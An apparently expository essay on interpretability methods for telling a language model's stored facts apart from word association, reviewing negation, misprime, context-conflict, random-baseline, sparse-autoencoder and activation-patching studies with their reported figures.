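Psychologists have long tested people with a changed-subject question. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people say two, although Noah built the ark. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer, apparently by matching the question to a learned pattern. But people who give this answer usually know the story. So a failed changed-subject contrast shows that the subject didn't determine the answer on that prompt, not that the fact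 is missing. Asking directly who built the ark would test whether the model knows the fact.

A less obvious problem with changing the relation is that parts of the model can keep raising the score of the old answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) measured how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8B, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, adds to the score of each possible answer. Some heads read mainly from the subject and raise the same facts whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised "basketball". Other heads read mainly from the relation and raise many countries, largely regardless of the subject. The right answer tends to score highest because both groups raise it.

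In a model that works like this, "8" could stay readable when the question is about a spider's wings, even if the model goes on to answer "0". Finding "8" is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the relation. The better test is whether "8" falls relative to "0", which is the same measure with "0" in place of "6". The heads that read from the relation create the opposite risk, because they could change an answer from a sport to a country without using the subject. Passing this contrast alone therefore doesn't show that the model used the subject.

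Word order also matters, because attention brings in only earlier words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" comes before the relation, so changing the relation can't affect the state at "Colosseum", and C will be zero there regardless of what the model has stored. The spider prompts avoid this problem because "legs", "eyes" or "wings" comes before "webs".

### Swapping roles

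Reversing the roles gives the tightest control over vocabulary because both prompts contain the same words, so counting which words occur together gives the same answer for both. EWoK uses this idea in test items that reorder a context. The main risk is that one order describes a more likely event, such as a cat chasing a mouse, so a model can assign the roles without using the grammar.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided this by using events that are equally plausible with the roles reversed. They started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", and wrote a passive version of each with the same meaning and another version with the two people swapped. In four models of up to 8 billion parameters, two sentences had more similar hidden states when they shared grammar than when they shared meaning. People's similarity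 ratings did not follow that pattern. But some attention heads reliably tracked who did what, independently of the grammar.

The answer is a better measure here than the overall similarity of hidden states. The states for "A spider is chasing a beetle" and "A beetle is chasing a spider" might be nearly the same, even though a small difference between them determines whether the model answers 8 or 6 legs.

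Reversing the roles is different from asking for a fact backwards. If a model learned the fact from the sentence "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the father of B?" asks for it backwards, because it gives B and asks for A. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) identifies two possible causes of failure on such questions: the order in which the model learned the fact, or a poor grasp of how "father" relates to "son". Its experiments use a separate contrast for each. A researcher testing for association should keep the direction of the question the same.

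### Negation

Inserting "not" changes the truth of a sentence while leaving almost every word in place. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), the best-known early test, added negations to the LAMA sentences and compared the answers of five models, including BERT. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the largest group of facts, it gave the same top answer with and without the negation 45 percent of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older type of network, the figure was 89 percent. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly predicted words that co-occur with the subject, regardless of "not".

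They acknowledge a weakness in the test. The model must always fill the gap, but a sentence like "Lexus is not owned by" has thousands of true completions and no single right answer. BERT-large offered Ferrari, which is correct. For sentences of the form "The capital of X is not", the top words included "listed" and "known", which are also reasonable, but a researcher who looked only at cities would have missed them. The spider version above avoids this problem by naming two animals, so that only one answer is correct.

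A model can also score low on negated prompts and still be quite sensitive to "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". Each pair had two candidate answers, one for each version. Accuracy was 92 to 97 percent without the negation and 45 to 58 percent with it, where guessing gives 50. Yet adding "not" moved the balance between the two candidates in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, meaning that C, measured at the output, was positive for those pairs.

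The models nearly always responded to "not", but often not strongly enough to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to attention in later layers, which strengthens the affirmative answer again. When they blocked attention to other words from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral. These figures use the best starting layer for each model, so they probably overstate the gain somewhat.

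They also applied the logit lens to what attention adds in the middle layers. When the prompt ruled out gases, the top words included "solid", and when it ruled out places in Asia, they included "America". Using another language model as a grader, they found at least one such word for more than 80 percent of prompts. This test is lenient because ten words from each of nine layers give 90 chances of a match. Still, the matches peaked around layer 14 in Llama 3.1, where switching off attention also reduced accuracy the most. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) places the most influential components of GPT-2 Small in layers four to six of 12.

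Conversely, a word that the prompt rules out can rise in the readout before later layers push it down. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. Such a prompt might ask for the capital of France but forbid "Paris". This tests obedience, not knowledge, but the readings apply to any prompt with a negation. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word stayed near zero through layer 21 of 28, then climbed. It peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model went on to obey, but kept rising when the model disobeyed.

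Among questions where the model strongly favoured the forbidden word to begin with, the word's final probability was 0.22 when the model obeyed the instruction and 0.86 when it didn't. Without the instruction, the probabilities for these two groups of questions were almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.94. A researcher who stopped at layer 25 and saw "Paris" rising might conclude that the model had missed the "not", but in many cases that would be wrong. The rise comes in the late layers of this model rather than the middle ones, and Rana studied no other model.

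Rana's paper also shows why a suspected sign of failure needs its own control. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so this pattern didn't distinguish failures from successes. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison. A better sign was whether the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability, which happened in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes.

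### A misleading word nearby

Instead of changing the question, a researcher can leave it alone and add a word that should make no difference. The correct answer stays the same, so any change is the effect of the added word. Kassner and Schütze took facts that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a single word and a question mark in front, which they called a misprime. Their four versions differ in how tempting the word is. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, for the largest group of facts:

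| Added before "Munich is located in" | How they chose the word | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs? | At random | 22.1 |
| Somalia? | The answer to another question of the same type | 48.3 |
| Prussia? | One of the model's own highly ranked wrong answers | 59.9 |
| Prussia?, then 20 neutral sentences | As above, but further away | 41.2 |

The random word serves as a baseline. Even the irrelevant "Dinosaurs?" caused a 22-point drop, so only about 38 of the 60 points lost with "Prussia?" were lost because it is a tempting answer.

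BERT-large was easily misled when it only slightly preferred its original answer. It gave Moscow as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, with a log-probability of −1.2 against −1.6 for Kiev. That small gap suggests a guess from a Russian-sounding name more than a stored fact. After "Kiev?", Moscow fell to −6.1 and Kiev rose to almost 0. By contrast, the model still called a beagle a dog after "Pigeon?", though only narrowly. Misprimes therefore test how strongly a model prefers an answer. A model can know a fact and still be distracted, so a failure is hard to interpret, but resistance to a strong misprime is fairly good evidence against simple association.

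Irrelevant words in a prompt also affect later models' answers. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", and gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas. For each of 109 prompts like these, they compared the completion with one from a control prompt that lacked the first sentence. They scored a prompt 1 if the full prompt's completion was closer in meaning to the added concept, 0 if the control's was closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The average is the Leak-Rate, which would be about 50 percent for a model with no leakage. All 13 models scored higher, from 67 to 78 percent on one similarity measure. Versions trained to follow instructions tended to leak more than versions without that training.

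A concept in the prompt can leak into a model's answer even when it describes someone other than the person the answer is about. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) showed this in *Guilt by Association* with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Leakage stayed above chance in all nine models they tried, and in four of them it was higher than when both sentences were about the same person. So the leakage can't be explained only by models inferring one trait of a person from another, such as guessing that a man who likes yellow drives a school bus.

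*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) objects that the usual measure compares single words with whole sentences, which may not be comparable. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how far a sentence shifted four models' probabilities from "he" towards "she", or the reverse, compared with a neutral sentence. This is again the difference between contrasts, with pronouns in place of 8 and 6. When someone walked past a cosmetics store, or another place or activity with a stereotyped gender, the average shift was 81 percent as large as when the person went in and shopped there.

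Newer or larger models still seem susceptible. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tests whether a model leaks a word it was told to hide, and cites work in which larger models leaked more.

In the spider set, leakage from the word "webs" will probably make "spider" readable on the insect prompt too, even in a model that correctly answers "6".

### A false statement in the context

A stronger distraction is a whole sentence that contradicts the fact. The question stays the same, and the researcher checks whether the model gives the answer it learned in training or the one in the contradicting sentence. Neither answer is simply correct, because people often want a model to accept new information from the prompt and sometimes want it to resist. The test therefore measures whether the model follows its training or the prompt, and it provides little evidence about stored knowledge unless the researcher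 has first checked that the model has stored the fact.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, made that check with 10,000 facts that GPT-2 Small completed correctly. They gave the model prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and in 96 percent of cases it ranked the false answer above the true one. In early layers, the logit lens showed the true answer mainly at the subject and the false answer where the prompt states it. Both answers appeared at the last token after six or seven of the 12 layers. There, the false answer was strongest at layer 10 and slightly weaker at the end.

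Two attention heads accounted for about 70 percent of the total push against the false answer. They lowered "Google" rather than raising "Apple". A measure based on the difference between two answers can therefore move towards the true one even if the true answer becomes no more likely, so a study should report both log-probabilities as well as D and C. Removing the two heads cut the share of true answers from 4.1 to 0.7 percent, and multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised it to about 50 percent.

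In *Memory vs. Context?*, a much broader study, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts follow the pattern "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". At each layer they took the log-probability of the answer in the context minus that of the memorised answer, which is D for those two candidates. In every family of models, the two log-probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This result shows where a preference becomes readable with the logit lens. Because the lens does poorly in early layers, the model may favour one answer sooner than the readings show.

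Their results also show that testing a single wording is unreliable. Changing only the form of the question moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0 percent of the time in the question-and-answer format and 95 percent of the time after "Of course, the capital of". Someone who tested only one of these prompts would conclude that the model never follows its memory, or that it almost always does. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the share of context answers from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it in many other models.

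Fouilhé and colleagues also asked each question without the false statement. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not name any of the books' authors, so their low rate of correct answers after a false statement shows only that they had not memorised the answers. Models above about a billion parameters named the right capital at least 85 percent of the time, so the false statements about capitals did contradict what those models had stored.

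Another of their variations tests whether a model uses the whole statement or only picks up a word in it. They changed "The capital of Poland is London" to say that it is *not* London. Pythia-160M chose the city in the context 96 percent of the time with the first version and 97 percent with the second, so mentioning the city was enough. In Pythia-12B the figure fell from 51 to 9 percent, which shows that the larger model used the "not". A test with only the plain false statement would have missed this difference.

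### Checking the control set itself

A control set can contain a shortcut that its designers didn't notice. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) describe one in their own work, *Logical subspace in LLMs*. They were looking for a small part of the hidden state that logical inference depends on, and needed other tasks for comparison. In one of these tasks, the model reads statements about invented categories, such as "all blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", and then judges whether Hannah is a snick.

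In an early build of the true/false test, the category in the question was missing from the statements whenever the right answer was "false". A rule that answers "true" if the queried word appears, and "false" otherwise, got all 800 items right without using any logic. Qwen3-8B's score of 99.8 percent on this build was therefore no evidence of deduction. In the repaired version, every queried category appears in the statements, and some false items reverse a stated rule. Qwen3-8B scored 73.6 percent on this version, where guessing gives 50. Some of that drop may come from the new items being harder, so it doesn't prove that the model had relied on the word rule.

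The spider set has a similar flaw if it contains only the original and the two changed-subject prompts. The rule "say 6 if the prompt contains 'caught', otherwise 8" gets all three right. Adding the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that eats what gets caught in webs is" breaks the rule, because the prompt contains "caught" but the answer is 8. Simple rules like this take minutes to write, and running them on a control set before testing any model shows which scores would not be evidence of stored knowledge.

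## Baselines in which there is no fact to retrieve

Nearly every contrasting prompt has a correct answer, so the model still has something to retrieve. Another kind of negative control removes the fact and measures how much of the reading remains, which is the part that does not depend on retrieval. Researchers can remove the fact from the prompt, check how high wrong answers rank in the readout, or run the whole method on labels or models that contain no facts.

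The table applies eight such baselines to the spider prompt. For each baseline, the last column gives an explanation that the comparison cannot rule out, even if the original reading clearly beats the baseline.

| Baseline | Version for the spider prompt | What could still explain the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | "The number of legs on the animal is" | Association with "spins" or "webs" |
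| Invented name | "The number of legs on a dravok is", compared with "a spider" | Words that often occur near the real name |
| Inserted cue words | A passage on tax law with "spins" and "webs" added | Association that needs the whole phrase |
| Plausible wrong answer | The rank of "fly", compared with "spider" | A stronger association of "webs" with "spider" than with "fly" |
| Another question's answer | The rank of "beaver", from a question about dams | Any association with the words in this prompt |
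| Frequency correction | The score of "spider" minus its average on unrelated prompts | Association between pairs of words |
| Shuffled labels | A probe trained on a random leg count for each animal | Associations that match the true labels |
| Untrained model | The same lens or probe on a model with random weights | Anything learned in training, including associations |

### Removing the subject

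"The number of legs on the animal is" has no correct answer, so any probability that the model gives to "8" comes from the rest of the prompt. The difference

log p(object | subject, relation) − log p(object | relation)

measures what the subject adds. It has the same form as PMI, with the model's probabilities in place of counts. Suppose a model gives "8" a probability of 0.60 on the full prompt. If the figure without the subject is 0.15, the subject has made "8" four times as likely. If it is 0.55, the answer would have appeared anyway. A small difference doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, though. For a dog the answer is "4", which is probably also the default for an unnamed animal, so the word "dog" would add little even in a model that knows the fact.

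Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, ran this test on BERT-large by replacing the subject of each prompt with the model's blank token. "Steve Jobs was born in" became "[MASK] was born in", which doesn't identify the person. For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers with the subject correlated above 0.6 with the distribution without it.

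They also built a balanced set of questions for the 41 relations in LAMA, in which each object is the right answer equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48 percent of its items on average in LAMA, but only 8 percent in the balanced set. BERT's five most common predictions covered 58 percent of the items in LAMA and still covered 52 percent in the balanced set, and its accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent.

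On LAMA items about where a person worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" got 11 percent right, and "x was born in y" got 40 percent. The second prompt is about birthplace, but its default answers are much closer to the correct answers in LAMA.

Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT's answers were mostly guesses, moderately guided by the subject. The subject did help, since always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7 percent on the balanced set. These figures are dated, but the baseline is still useful. Models that only continue text have no blank token, so researchers must choose a stand-in such as "the animal" or "it". Each stand-in has its own default answers, so averaging over several is safer.

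### Invented names

Replacing a real name with an invented one keeps the grammar of the question but leaves no fact to retrieve. A model can't have stored the capital of Dravonia if the name doesn't appear in its training text, but the name can still suggest an answer.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much names give away. They fitted a simple classifier to facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested it on LAMA items, which the training facts did not include. For a relation r and a subject whose name consists of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, it scores each object o as

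P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

This classifier contains no language model, but it got 24.6 percent of LAMA right, compared with 17.3 percent for always choosing the most common object for the relation. Using the names raised the score for manufacturers from 8.9 to 62.0 percent, because a product's name can include its manufacturer's, as in "BMW M Coupe". It raised the score for membership of organisations from 2.2 to 59.6 percent, apparently because subjects with "football" in their names are likely to belong to FIFA.

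Other researchers had already made a version of LAMA that leaves out items whose names help a model guess the answer. Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base, with LAMA's handwritten prompts, got 21.8 percent of that version right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.8 percent.

An invented name should therefore resemble the real one. To test whether a model has stored Enrico Fermi's birthplace, the right comparison is an invented Italian name of similar length, since a random string of letters would not suggest Italy as his name does. If "Rome" is just as high in the readout for the invented name, the model is predicting it from the sound of the name.

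A large gap between the real and the invented name is harder to interpret, because "Fermi" appeared in training near "Rome", "Chicago" and "reactor", while the invented name did not appear at all. The gap therefore reflects both the facts stored in the model about Fermi and the associations between his name and other words.

### Cue words in unrelated text

The opposite approach keeps the cue words but replaces the rest of the prompt with unrelated text, for instance by putting "webs" in a passage about tax law. If "spider" still appears in the readout, the cue word is enough to produce it.

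In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method on a different kind of readout. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and interpret them by looking at the text that activates them. In several earlier studies, researchers had picked out features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and concluded that these features represent reasoning. But reasoning text is also full of words like "wait" and "let", so the features might respond only to those words.

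In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature they found the tokens that activated it most, and inserted a few of them into the web text. They measured the effect as

d = (mean activation with the tokens − mean activation without them) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation pools both sets of texts. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded to the inserted tokens. This range includes weak effects, down to d = 0.2. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports most fully, between 23 and 66 features out of 100 showed a large effect, with d at or above 0.8. Even these numbers may be somewhat high, because the study tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature. The comparison text also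 contained no inserted words at all. Adding random words, as Kassner and Schütze did with "Dinosaurs?", would show how much of the effect comes from merely disrupting the text.

The study then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. It used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature detects and to write counterexamples over up to ten rounds. These were either non-reasoning text that pushed the feature above half its maximum activation or paraphrases of real reasoning that left it below 5 percent. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

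That result is striking, but the test was hard to pass. The study did not apply the same procedure to a feature whose meaning is not in doubt. Without such a positive control, it is hard to know whether these features are bad or whether almost any feature would fail. The study also judged features one at a time, and Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many of them.

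They offer a mathematical reason to expect features that track cue words. Suppose that the hidden state during reasoning is

h = a v + b g

where v is the direction of a recurring cue word, and g is a random vector of average squared length 1, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The second part stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. An autoencoder pays a penalty, of strength λ, for each bit of activity in its features. In this simplified model, the share of the second part that survives is at most

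√(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

At u = 1 the limit is 48 percent. Spreading the same content over nine times as many directions raises u to 3 and lowers the limit to 0.3 percent. The cue word sits in a single direction, so it is much easier to keep. Lenses have no such penalty, so neither this argument nor the 45 to 90 percent figure applies to them, although the same insertion test would work on a lens.

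### Wrong answers in the same readout

Finding "spider" at rank 8 among 50,000 tokens is weaker evidence of stored knowledge if "fly" is at rank 9. A wrong answer used for comparison should be of the same type as the right one and about as common. Ideally it should also be associated with the cue words, as "fly" is with "webs", because the right answer would too easily outrank a word that nothing in the prompt suggests.

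Another option is to use the answers to other test questions. A researcher who has already decoded the layers for a hundred two-step questions can shuffle the middle words among the questions and score them again without rerunning the model. Suppose the right middle word is in the top ten at some layer for 70 questions, and the shuffled word is for 25. Then lenient scoring and common words can account for about 25 of the 70 successes, and the other 45 depend on the particular prompt. Shuffling doesn't show whether those 45 come from retrieval or association, because "webs" could suggest "spider" rather than "beaver" by association alone.

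### Correcting for common words

Some words rank high in every readout. To correct for this at layer ℓ, a researcher can subtract a word's average score on unrelated prompts:

corrected score = log p_ℓ(word | prompt) − average of log p_ℓ(word | unrelated prompts)

This removes fixed preferences of the kind that Belrose and colleagues measured in the logit lens.

A small replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 shows what can happen without such a correction. It compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model went on to predict, using 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. When the replication set all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in the matrix J to zero, the J-lens did better at 7 of the 11 layers in GPT-2 small.

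The win was misleading. Across the 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came top, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries in J came from two dimensions in which GPT-2's hidden states are known to have abnormally large values. Because common tokens are often the right prediction, a lens can score well by ranking them first every time, without extracting any information about the prompt.

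Token frequency also distorted the ordinary ranks. Both lenses include a constant from the model's final step, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. At the first layer, subtracting the constant moved the J-lens's rank for the right token from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 25,000, so the J-lens beat random there only with the constant included. The logit lens's rank worsened from 43 to 910 at the same layer, but it still ranked the right token better than the J-lens at every layer, so frequency did not explain its lead.

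This replication is weak evidence against the J-lens itself. It used models of at most 355 million parameters and estimated J from 30 stretches of text, later 150, where Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Most importantly, the main test was next-token prediction, where Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens the worst of three lenses. A second test, on tokens up to five places ahead, also favoured the logit lens. But the replication did not test whether the J-lens finds unstated middle words like "spider", which is the main reason to use it.

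Correcting for frequency lowers the scores of words that are common everywhere. "Spider" is fairly rare, so the correction would barely lower its score and would not remove its association with "webs".

### Shuffled labels

A probe raises a further problem because it learns from labelled examples. If it predicts the right label, the information may have been in the hidden state, or the probe may have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the memorisation. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. They then define

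selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their main example was labelling parts of speech, with 45 possible labels. They read the hidden states of ELMo, an older type of network that Kassner and Schütze also tested. The probes were either linear (a single matrix and a constant) or small networks with one hidden layer. The last row of the table is for a network with untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

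| Probe | Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

For the linear probe on layer 1, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. The large network is 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it also learns 92.8 percent of the random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

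The probe's accuracy is slightly higher at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read at layer 1, and that the probe uses it to look up the word's usual part of speech. The higher accuracy may therefore not show that ELMo represents parts of speech at layer 1. A researcher who uses a probe to track a fact through the layers could similarly mistake the layer where the subject's name is easiest to read for the layer where the model retrieves the fact.

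*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single label, whereas real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The task may therefore be rather trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. So accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, because some hidden states make memorising easier than others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presented control tasks as a baseline in November 2026.

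For factual probes, the baseline depends on how the researcher splits the data. Suppose a probe reads a city's country from its hidden state, and the control task assigns each city a random country. If the same cities appear in training and testing, the control shows how much the probe can memorise. If the test cities are new, no probe can beat chance on the random labels, so a probe that predicts the real countries well will almost automatically have high selectivity. Under either split, the control doesn't show whether the hidden state at "Toronto" contains "Canada" because the model stores the fact or because the two words often occur together.

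### Models with random weights

A model with random weights has stored no facts, so anything a method finds in it comes from the method or the test data. Zhong and colleagues used this baseline to check whether the higher accuracy of tuned prompts meant that BERT stored more facts than anyone had thought. Researchers had begun to tune prompts automatically on known facts, and accuracy on the LAMA benchmark kept rising. Zhong and colleagues' own method, which replaced the words of the prompt with adjustable vectors, reached 48.6 percent with BERT-base, compared with 31.1 percent for handwritten prompts.

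They then tuned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. It got 19.9 percent of the facts right, compared with 50.8 percent for the trained model on the same items. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers came from prompts that made it give the most common answer for the relation. For continents, that answer is Antarctica, which is correct for 72 percent of the items. Tuned prompts also biased the trained model toward the most common answer, and it placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

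Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't give the share of facts that BERT had stored, because a trained model may be better at exploiting such patterns. Zhong and colleagues therefore separated out the items that the word-counting classifier or a retrained random BERT could answer. Tuning raised accuracy from 41.5 to 75.6 percent on these easy items and from 24.3 to 33.0 percent on the rest. So most of the improvement was on facts that a model could guess from the training data, but some of it probably came from better recall.

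Random baselines had a similar effect on work with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would activate. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models. The test did not give high scores to everything, since scores were near chance when the input vectors were fresh noise for every token.

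Features in random models tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description such as "activates on the word 'web'" can be accurate without showing anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random models as a baseline and measuring how abstract features are.

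Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. These baselines scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 compared with 0.72). They scored about the same on editing (0.73 compared with 0.72), where a successful edit makes the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French.

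The baseline that came closest was only partly random. Its directions could move during training until their cosine similarity with their random starting points fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36 percent of each direction's squared length. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and the share of variation in the hidden states that the autoencoder could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, so training the directions does help. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Given these two studies, a high score on those measures is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Researchers who edit hidden states use random directions as a baseline for the same reason.

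Methods that describe hidden states in sentences need a different baseline, because the descriptions come from a second language model with knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave this second model the original text instead of the hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, this text-only baseline averaged 64 percent correct across six kinds of factual question. A method that trains the second model to read hidden states also averaged 64 percent, and Patchscopes, which needs no training, averaged 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline did better than both methods.

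Patchscopes did poorly even with lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if inserting the hidden state at any layer of the second model produces it. Shuffled answers are a useful check on this kind of scoring.

Li and colleagues also tested pairs of models that knew different things, and the descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the second model, which wrote them. A description such as "this is about Paris, the capital of France" may show only that the second model knows the capital. A fair test therefore needs a question that the second model can't answer from the text alone. Lenses avoid this particular problem because they contain no second model.

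The random model is a weak baseline for telling knowledge from co-occurrence because it has never seen any text, so it lacks word associations as well as facts. If "spider" appears in the trained model's layers and not in the random one's, training put it there, but that could happen whether the model learned a fact or only a word association. One variant that Heap and colleagues tested is slightly better because it keeps the trained vectors for individual tokens, which may preserve some associations between words. A better baseline would be a model trained on the same text with the words of each passage in random order. It could learn that "webs" and "spider" occur together, but would have much less chance to learn which animal spins webs and which gets caught in them.

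## Testing whether the model uses the decoded word

The decoded word "spider" could score above all of these baselines and still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers either replace a whole hidden state with the one from another prompt or change only the part that corresponds to one concept. Replacing the whole state requires fewer assumptions, but the narrower edit shows more about which concept the model uses.

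### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and stores every hidden state. The contrasting run uses a prompt of the same length with a different answer, such as "The number of legs on the animal that builds dams is". The patched run repeats the contrasting prompt, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one stored from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

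To measure the change, let D be log p(8) − log p(4) at the model's output. Then

effect = [D(patched) − D(contrasting)] / [D(clean) − D(contrasting)]

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change D, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose D is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the contrasting run, and replacing the layer-12 state of "dams" with that of "webs" raises D to 1. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, and the model now prefers "8" to "4" on a question about beavers.

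The result of a patch is known in advance at two places. The prompts are identical up to the word "legs", so a patch there has an effect of exactly 0. A patch at the last token after the last layer has an effect of exactly 1, because the output depends on nothing else. Both results are useful for finding bugs, but neither is evidence about the model.

The result of a patching experiment depends on how the patch's effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend using the difference between the model's scores for two answers, because probability can miss parts of the model that work against the right answer. In one of their tasks, the contrasting prompt had already lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and measuring probability missed an attention head that was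 pushing the answer down. On factual questions, patches at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the difference in scores.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the contrasting prompt into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Patching in clean states shows which states are enough to restore the answer, while patching in contrasting states shows which are necessary for it. If the model stored "spider" at two tokens and either copy was enough, restoring one would bring back "8", but replacing one with a contrasting state would leave the answer unchanged.

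A large effect at "webs" doesn't show that the model uses "spider", because the patch copies everything that differs between the two states, including the identity of the word "webs" and any direct link from it to "8".

### Causal tracing and the search for stored facts

Causal tracing, an early form of patching for facts, used noise instead of a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took prompts such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and then restored one clean state at a time. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

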